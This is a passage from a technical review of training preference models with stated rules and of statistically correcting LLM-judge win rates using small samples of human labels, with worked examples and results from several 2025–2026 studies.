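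An ordinary preference model with 7 billion parameters scored 51.0% without the criterion and 86.7% when the team added it to the input. Training the model on about 34,000 examples, a mixture of reversal pairs and general comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, raised its accuracy to 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge with the same criteria, scored 90.1%. The specialized training didn't substantially reduce general accuracy, which rose from 81.8% to 83.8% on RewardBench without any added criterion and fell from 77.6% to 77.2% on votes from Chatbot Arena.

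The near-perfect score comes from test pairs made the same way as the training pairs, and the team designed them to be easy to judge once the criterion was known. On other researchers' dataset of conflicting instructions, training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

Pitis and colleagues also give a simple bound on the error. Write Δ for the true score gap under the right rule, D for the model's predicted gap under that rule, and D′ for its predicted gap under the rule it actually receives. Adding and subtracting D gives

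|Δ − D′| ≤ |Δ − D| + |D − D′|

The term |Δ − D| is the model's error when it has the right rule, and |D − D′| is the extra error from giving it the wrong one. A developer with a single protocol can remove the extra error by stating the same rule every time. The developer then has to reduce |Δ − D| through better training.

A few labelled comparisons may be enough to write the rule. The team had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as five invented users would, then write a profile of each user from 32 of their choices. The trained preference model predicted 76.2% of the users' other choices with these profiles, compared with 52.8% without a profile and 80.3% with their true profiles. Real people would probably be harder to summarize, since GPT-4 Turbo both simulated the users and wrote their profiles.

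Models also follow rules poorly when the rules conflict with their usual preferences. A model told to rate bad answers higher should agree with people's ordinary preferences less than half the time. On the Chatbot Arena pairs, the preference model agreed with those preferences 64.8% of the time before the specialized training and 51.8% after it. GPT-4 Turbo did better at 39.3%, but that is still far from a full reversal.

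### New rules and real raters

A model trained with stated rules is most useful if it can also follow rules it has never seen. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and 50 for a benchmark called RABench. Their preference model, built on Qwen3-8B, takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, writes out its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the responses. Four large language models labelled the training data by consensus. They also labelled the benchmark, and two people checked each ranking. The team kept 1,002 rankings that both people accepted, equivalent to about 31,800 pairs.

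RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of these pairs correctly. Qwen3-8B scored 71.3% before training, and the best of three ordinary preference models scored 71.4%. When the team removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4%. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the input no longer showed which of the 50 principles applied. The labels also favour RewardAnything somewhat, because it learned from the same four models that produced them.

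*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracted its principles from human raters' written explanations. It started from 40,821 pairs of responses in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection, for which up to three people had explained their opinion of each response. A language model turned the explanations into yes-or-no judgments, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The team kept only principles on which the raters' explanations matched, which reduced the initial 1.2 million extractions to about 33,000 examples covering 1,414 principles. The preference model learned to predict yes or no for one response and one principle, and its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

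The team built PrincipleBench to test rule-following with human labels. It has 487 pairs of responses in which all three raters agreed that one response met a principle and the other didn't. The principles include clarity, accuracy, relevance and lack of repetition. By contrast, RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a model can recognize correct answers.

| Preference model | PrincipleBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
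|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, principle in the input | 91.6% | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Standard, same prompts and responses | 89.5% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| RewardAnything | 73.5% | 83.1% | 62.6% |

RLBFF's lead over the standard model on PrincipleBench is about ten items out of 487, which could be due to chance. Its leads on the general tests are larger, but the team chose a principle to suit each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the JudgeBench score fell to 70.9%, only two points above the standard model. RewardAnything compares responses, and it got credit only if it chose correctly with the responses in either order, which partly explains its low scores on PrincipleBench and JudgeBench. On JudgeBench it was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

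The benefit of stating the rule seems to depend on how often the rule conflicts with general quality. An ordinary preference model is right about half the time on the reversal pairs, up to 71% of the time on RABench and 89.5% on PrincipleBench. No protocol favours repetition or factual errors, so a model can do well on PrincipleBench without reading the principle. Testing whether a preference model follows an unusual rule requires pairs on which the rule changes which response is preferred. *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of this kind, has 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles. Each response comes with three wordings of the prompt that make it the preferred one.

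### Choosing how much each example counts

Increasing one domain's share of the training examples doesn't reliably improve results in that domain. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, combined 50,000 comparisons from a general mix with 50,000 from one domain at a time and trained policies directly on them. The gains didn't consistently appear in the added domain, partly because the two responses in a pair may not differ in the way that matters there.

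Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, replace the single number a with a separate weight for each comparison. They begin with equal weights and train a preference model. They then calculate, for each comparison, how the loss on a small trusted set from the target domain would change if that comparison had counted slightly more. This derivative runs back through the training process itself. Comparisons that would lower the target loss gain weight, the others lose weight, and the cycle repeats:

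new weight = max(0, old weight − step size × derivative)

In one experiment, the training data were 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena users, and the target was mathematics, science and coding comparisons labelled by qualified raters or by checking the answers. With equal weights on the votes, the loss on unseen target comparisons was 0.663, barely below the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. With learned weights, it was 0.557. The Arena data therefore contained useful examples for the specialist protocol, but the other votes outweighed them when all votes counted equally.

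The same method also helped when some of the labels came from a language model. The team combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 comparisons labelled by Gemini 3 Flash. Training on this mixture with equal weights worked no better than training on the human votes alone, despite using more than three times as much data. With learned weights, training on the mixture worked better than training on either source alone.

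Driss and colleagues also found that, for every number of specialist comparisons they tried, holding back 250 to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all of them. They report losses only for the target domains, so it isn't clear how much general accuracy is lost through reweighting. When two rules conflict and the model can't tell which one applies, reweighting can only move the model towards the rule in the trusted set, not make it follow both.

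### Getting more from each specific example

A label records which response a rater preferred, while a written critique also records why. Critiques should therefore convey trade-offs efficiently, but they are expensive, so *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human critiques for only 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs, all from HelpSteer3. The other 48,000, which covered general assistance, code, mathematics, safety and fiction, had only labels.

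The preference model in this study writes a critique of its own before choosing. A separate model, used only in training, learns from the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It then counts how many points the preference model's critique gets right (m), omits (u) or misstates (e), and calculates

F = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one has an F of 6/9, or 0.67. The preference model receives a reward of 0 for a wrong choice, and 1 plus a multiple of F for a right one. This discourages correct choices made for bad reasons, which Lai and colleagues suspected had ruined a policy. The separate model can list key points for any pair, so it extends the standards in the human critiques to the 48,000 pairs that have no human critique.

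With Qwen3-4B as the base model, accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 75.2% with labels alone to 77.1%, and the average over six other benchmarks rose from 64.4% to 67.9%. With the larger Gemma3-12B, the full method averaged 70.3% over all seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for labels alone. The average was also 67.4% when the team used the key points only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, so the critiques helped only when the training method applied their standards to the rest of the data too.

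The improved preference model also produced a better policy. Li and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model with different preference models and tested them on IFEval, the automatically checked test of instruction-following. The model scored 84.8% before this training, 87.1% after training with the EnGRICH preference model, and 83.7% after training with the preference model that had learned from labels alone. Testing the policy directly is useful because, as the RewardBench 2 experiments found, a preference model's accuracy may not carry over to a policy of different origin.

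### Mixed training and the judge

A better preference model doesn't make a better evaluation if the judge keeps generic criteria. In the earlier example of the health service, its model and a generic one pick different responses on 40 of 100 prompts, and raters who follow the guidelines give the service's model a win rate of 70%. Write q for the share of those 40 prompts on which the judge follows the service's criteria. With the other 60 prompts counted as ties, the judge's win rate for the service's model is

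30% + 40% × q

At a q of 0.5 the judge's result is a draw, and at 0.9 it is 66%. The judge therefore picks the right winner only if it follows the intended criteria on more than half of the conflicts. A judge fine-tuned on a mixture in which generic labels outweigh specific ones by 80 to 20, with no rule in its input, could still have a q of zero. It needs either the rule in its input as well as the training examples, or new weights on its attribute readings, as in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

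Training the judge and the preference model on the same examples can also teach both models the same error, which the judge will then miss. Suppose the cautious response in the health service's comparisons is nearly always the shorter one. Both models can fit those labels by rewarding brevity alone. Best-of-n then selects two-line answers that contain no warning, and the judge rates them highly. Giving half of the examples to each model wouldn't prevent this, and testing on held-out comparisons from the same collection wouldn't reveal it, because the same pattern runs through all the data. Having the intended raters label responses that the preference models under test selected, and that neither model had trained on, would reveal the error.

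In the counselling study, GPT-4o labelled the training and test pairs and judged the finished policies, using the same seven principles each time. A preference model trained on all the counselling data matched GPT-4o's labels on 97.8% of test pairs. Two professional psychotherapists, who labelled a sample of 200 pairs, matched GPT-4o on 92% and 85%. The preference model's test accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts GPT-4o's labels, not how well it predicts therapists' labels.

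With GPT-4o as the judge, Zhang and colleagues' best policy beat GPT-4o's own replies 87% of the time, or 77% when both wrote replies of similar length. Zhang and colleagues also had the therapists compare 100 pairs from each setting, and the therapists clearly preferred the policy too. They agreed with GPT-4o's verdict 82.5% of the time, so the win rate on those pairs could be off by up to 17.5 points. Even an error of that size would leave the policy ahead, so the circular design probably did no more than exaggerate the result, though the same error could easily reverse a closer contest.

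None of these studies measured whether mixed training brings an LLM judge's win rates closer to those of the intended raters. Most report accuracy on labelled pairs, and the policy results come mainly from LLM judges or automatic checks. Driss and colleagues came closest by testing how well a preference model's average scores reproduced a ranking of chatbots based on human votes. Over nine tests on chatbots held out from training, the median rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights learned to predict individual votes, and 0.95 with weights learned to reproduce the ranking. The learned weights directly reduced one kind of evaluation error, but the tests compared whole chatbots, which usually differ more than two policies steered by rival preference models.

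A direct test would be to train several preference models and several judges with different values of a, then have the intended raters and every judge compare the same new responses. The difference between the human win rate and each judge's would show how much the mixture had helped. Zhang and colleagues had most of what this test requires, including therapists, a judge and a policy. But they trained their policies on counselling data alone, and compared the mixture with the alternatives only by accuracy on two sets of labelled pairs, the counselling test and RewardBench.

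## Correcting the judge with a small sample of human labels

Even a judge trained on the intended criteria makes errors, and some of them will favour one system. If people also grade a small random sample of the comparisons, a researcher can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it from the win rate. The researcher can then use thousands of the judge's verdicts without assuming that they are correct.

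### Subtracting the judge's average error

The usual method is prediction-powered inference. The name dates from 2023, but survey statisticians have long used the same formula under another name, the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*. The judge grades a large set of pairs, and both the judge and people grade a smaller set drawn at random from the same source. The corrected win rate is

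judge's win rate on the large set − (judge's win rate on the small set − people's win rate on the small set)

The difference in brackets is the judge's average error. Suppose the judge gives a new system a win rate of 62% on 2,000 pairs. On 200 other pairs that people also labelled, the win rate is 61% by the judge's labels and 54% by people's. The judge overstates the win rate by 7 points on those pairs, so the corrected figure for the new system is 55%.

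Because the 200 pairs are a random sample, the judge's average error on them matches its average error on the rest, apart from chance. The correction is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is, though a poor judge makes it less precise. Without ties, the standard error is the square root of

J(1 − J)/N + (D − B²)/n

where J is the judge's win rate on the N pairs in the large set, D is the share of the n human-labelled pairs on which the judge and people disagree, and B is the judge's average error. At 85% agreement this is 0.62 × 0.38/2,000 + (0.15 − 0.07²)/200, or about 0.00084, and the standard error is 2.9 points. The 200 human labels alone would have given 54% with a standard error of 3.5 points. At 70% agreement the correction's standard error rises to 4.0 points, so the researcher would do better to ignore the judge. The break-even point in this example is about 77% agreement.

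Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human-labelled pairs. An unlimited supply of machine verdicts would reduce the standard error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Even at 85% agreement, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 61%, so it doesn't establish which system people prefer. The uncorrected interval, from 60% to 64%, looks far more decisive but is centred on the wrong number.

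The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated significance tests on uncorrected verdicts. With a strongly biased judge whose agreement with human raters had a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of the tests showed a significant difference between two equally good systems, when only 5% should have. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human labels where these existed didn't solve the problem, because the bias remained in all the other pairs.

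### Giving the judge less weight

A tuned version of the method, called PPI++, starts from the human win rate and lets the judge adjust it:

people's win rate + w × (judge's win rate on the large set − judge's win rate on the small set)

The bracket estimates how far the small sample happened to suit one system. A weight w of 1 gives the plain correction, and 0 gives the human labels alone. The most precise result comes from

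w = covariance of the judge's and people's verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts)

In the example, w is 0.65 at 85% agreement and 0.37 at 70%. The table gives each method's win rate, with the standard error in points.

| Method | 85% agreement | 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 54.0% (3.5) | 54.0% (3.5) |
| Plain correction | 55.0% (2.9) | 55.0% (4.0) |
| Tuned correction | 54.7% (2.6) | 54.4% (3.3) |

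With the tuned correction, 200 human labels are as informative as about 360 would be without it when the judge agrees with humans 85% of the time, but only as informative as about 230 when it agrees 70% of the time. The 70% case may be closer to ordinary practice, since *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of the human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset.

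The method is guaranteed to improve on human labels alone only when the sample is large, although its developers wrote that it always does. Researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few labels, and errors in the weight add noise to the result. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues show that the tuned version helps only if the correlation between judge and people exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.24 with 20. Using the same labels to set the weight and compute the estimate also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the labels in two and using each half to set the weight for the other, but with 20 labels the required correlation then rises to 0.35.

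Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the corrections on real Arena votes. They took three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge them, and kept a random tenth of the votes, about 40 to 50 per pairing, as the human labels. In three of the six combinations of judge and pairing, the uncorrected 90% intervals missed the true win rate in essentially all of 1,000 repetitions. The tuned intervals contained it about 90% of the time, but they were 27 to 30 points wide. The usual formula gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide from the human labels alone. The correction therefore removed the bias, but using the judges does not seem to have made the estimates more precise.

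### How many labels a judge can save

The saving in human labels depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With unlimited machine verdicts and a squared correlation of 0.3, a researcher can reach the same precision with 30% fewer human labels. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured savings of up to 12.2% with off-the-shelf judges and up to 24.8% with judges fine-tuned on people's verdicts about other models. At best, a team that needed 200 labels would need about 176 with an off-the-shelf judge or 150 with a fine-tuned one.

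The agreement rate is a poor guide to how many human labels the judge saves. In the lopsided contest described earlier, the judge agreed with the person on 80% of prompts and got the win rate exactly right, but the squared correlation between their labels was 0.01. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which makes each human label as useful as about one and a half without the judge, and advises dropping the judge below 0.2. The 70% judge in the worked example falls below that cutoff, at 0.15.

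Correction matters most when a model is better than its judge, because the judge can then rank a weaker model above it. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks two models against its own answers. Both models also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, one model gets 5 right and the other gets 10. The judge marks these correct answers as wrong, so it gives the weaker model 95 and the better one 90.

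Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts the judge supplies. This limit applies when the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model being evaluated succeeds at its task.

In the first part of the proof, the team used the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased correction based on the verdicts alone has lower variance than the tuned correction with the best weight. They then wrote the squared correlation in terms of the model's success rate, the judge's agreement rate and the share of failures that the judge catches, and showed that it never exceeds one half for any values the assumption permits.

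For example, suppose a model succeeds on 950 of 1,000 tasks and the judge makes 50 errors. At best, the judge catches all 50 failures and its errors are all false alarms, so half of the 100 answers it flags are failures. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.47, which makes each human label worth at most 1.9 labels used without the judge. If the 50 errors are all missed failures instead, the judge passes every answer, and its verdicts are useless even though 95% of them are correct.

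In practice, the savings were often well below the twofold limit. With GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, a human label was worth more than two labels used without a judge only when the judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts brought the savings close to the limit for some chatbots but never past it. Having the judge report a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat. The limit is higher for better judges. If a judge makes half as many errors as the model it grades, each human label could in principle be worth four.

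Many contests between preference models fall outside the theorem because the judge's agreement rate is higher than their win rates, which are near 50%. In the worked example, the agreement rate is 85% and the win rate is 54%. The squared correlation still limits the saving. When the judge and people both split about evenly between two systems, the correlation is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. To save more than half of the labels, the judge would have to agree with people on more than 85% of pairs.

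### Panels and learned combinations of judges

A panel of judges can raise the correlation by averaging out its members' independent errors. Suppose four judges all overstate a system's win rate by 6 points because they rate long answers too highly, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. Averaging the four reduces that standard deviation to 2 points but does not change the shared 6-point error.

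Judges from different model families probably share fewer errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human raters better than one large judge did. In the paper's own test of coaching models for dental hygiene students, comparing five judges revealed that one reported hallucinations none of the others found.

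A learned combination replaces the simple average of the judges' scores with a formula fitted to people's scores. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ten judges, each prompted to score one quality, such as clarity or truthfulness. The best learned combination explained 57.8% of the variation in the target scores, compared with 49.8% for the judges' average and 35.3% for the best single judge. When the team distorted the judges' scoring scales, the average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations lost much less.

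The target scores came from a language model playing 14 personas, from a child to a chief executive, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts real people. If the combination of judges' scores were learned from human labels, it could subtract a bias that all the judges share, but it couldn't detect something none of them noticed, such as an invented fact, because that wouldn't affect their scores.

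### Removing the effect of length

Another approach corrects one known bias without any new human labels. AlpacaEval's length-controlled version fits a logistic formula to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form,

P(judge prefers the new system) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + w × d))

where s is the difference between the systems, d is the difference in length between the two responses, and w is the weight the judge gives to length. The benchmark then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. If s is 0.19 and length typically adds 0.30, the judge prefers the new system 62% of the time, and the length-controlled figure is 55%.

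The length correction estimates what the judge would have preferred had the responses been equally long, which isn't necessarily what people prefer. Some longer answers are better because they contain more, and the correction may discount that too. Raters told to be strict about brevity would count length against a response rather than ignore it. Biases towards a confident tone or neat formatting also remain, and Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone can list and correct every bias by hand.

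A length-controlled judge or a panel of judges can still be useful in prediction-powered inference. Either may correlate better with people than a single raw judge, and the human labels remove any remaining average bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting a cheap judge was a more economical way to identify the best models than using a frontier judge.

### Sending unclear pairs to people

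*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research systems, recommends human evaluators for critical or ambiguous cases. Labeling the pairs the judge is unsure about seems the best use of people's time, but those pairs are not a random sample, so the plain correction can give a badly wrong result.

Suppose the judge has low confidence in its verdicts on 400 of 2,000 pairs. People label 160 of these and 40 of the other 1,600. The judge overstates the new system's win rate by 20 points on the low-confidence pairs and by 2.5 points on the rest, or 6 points overall. Among the 200 labelled pairs, the average error is 16.5 points. Subtracting that from the judge's win rate of 62% gives 45.5% instead of the correct 56%.

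The remedy is to divide each error by the chance that people would label that pair, here 0.4 for unclear pairs and 0.025 for the others. The weighted errors then average 6 points over the 2,000 pairs. If people label only the unclear pairs, weighting can't correct the estimate, because nobody checks the pairs on which the judge is confident. Similarly, Dorner and colleagues point out that letting the judge abstain creates a new bias if abstentions are related to how well the evaluated model performs.

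*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same weighting to websites that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare. Such websites need the extra precision, since in October 2026 the votes on Arena's mathematics leaderboard left the true rank of its top model anywhere from 1st to 29th. The paper's method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments. The paper also proves that some random sampling must continue as long as the judge is imperfect.

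### Adapting the judge to its annotators

Researchers can also use human labels to change the judge itself. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained 32 extra input vectors that go before the judge's prompt, leaving the language model unchanged. The training data were 9,615 shop-chatbot replies that three annotators had each rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization.

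Tuning raised all four small models' agreement with the annotators on all three qualities, and Qwen 3.5 9B overtook two hosted GPT judges. The gains are large partly because some untuned models gave mostly 1s and 2s. The team also used the test data to pick the better of two training variants, which slightly inflates the results. Putting the annotators' full guidelines in the prompt is simpler and sometimes achieved much of the same gain. It raised Qwen's Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76, but on the other two qualities it helped some models and hurt others.

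*PERSONAJUDGE* adapts a judge to one annotator at a time by showing it up to eight of that person's earlier verdicts. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 points over the unadapted judge. The annotators' spoken reasons helped most, while records of how they used the interface often made predictions worse.

An adapted judge still needs correcting. The labels used to adapt it can't also be used to measure its bias, because the judge will look more accurate on them than on new pairs. Arawjo applies this rule even when a researcher just reads a few disagreements and adjusts the prompt. A team with labels from an earlier evaluation can use those to adapt the judge, as Zhou and colleagues did, and keep the new labels for the correction.

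### Whom to ask, and about which responses

The correction moves the win rate towards the verdicts of whoever supplies the labels. For a preference model, the labels should come from the raters who produced its training data, or people like them, using the same guidelines and format. If the health service in the earlier example asked crowdworkers which answer was more helpful, the correction would give it an unbiased estimate of the wrong quantity. The raters shouldn't know which system wrote a response, and DeShong and colleagues advise never showing them the judge's scores.

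People should label responses that the preference models under comparison picked, or that the policies under comparison wrote after training, because a judge's reliability depends on what it is grading. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 detected people's choices fairly well when Claude Opus 4 was compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely better than chance when Claude Opus 4 was compared with a Qwen model. If two policies are each compared with a common baseline, people should label both policies' responses to the same prompts, so that differences between prompts cancel out.

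Each new generation of models needs fresh labels, because the judge's bias can change with the model, as it did for the Remote Labor Index judge. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) offers a partial alternative, using the gaps between automatic and human win rates for earlier models to set an interval for a new model's human win rate. The intervals contained the human win rate for all 73 Arena models tested, and their median width was 6.7 points, about the same as an interval from 600 human labels. The method works only if the judge's errors on the new model are similar to its errors on the earlier ones.

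Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system and treats 15 as the minimum. Thirty labels are enough to reveal a large bias but not to show which of two closely matched systems is better, since 30 labels alone leave a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A researcher needs about 1,200 human labels to have an 80% chance of showing that a system with a true win rate of 54% beats its rival. Adding a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time and grades a very large number of pairs reduces this to about 600. For long answers that take seven minutes to compare, the judge saves about 70 hours of reading.

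With a fixed number of labels, one label on each of 600 pairs gives a more precise win rate than three on each of 200, because labels vary between pairs as well as between raters. A few repeats are still worth collecting to check the raters' consistency. Arawjo also asks researchers to publish the judge's exact version and prompt, how they sampled the pairs and recruited the raters, and the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores.
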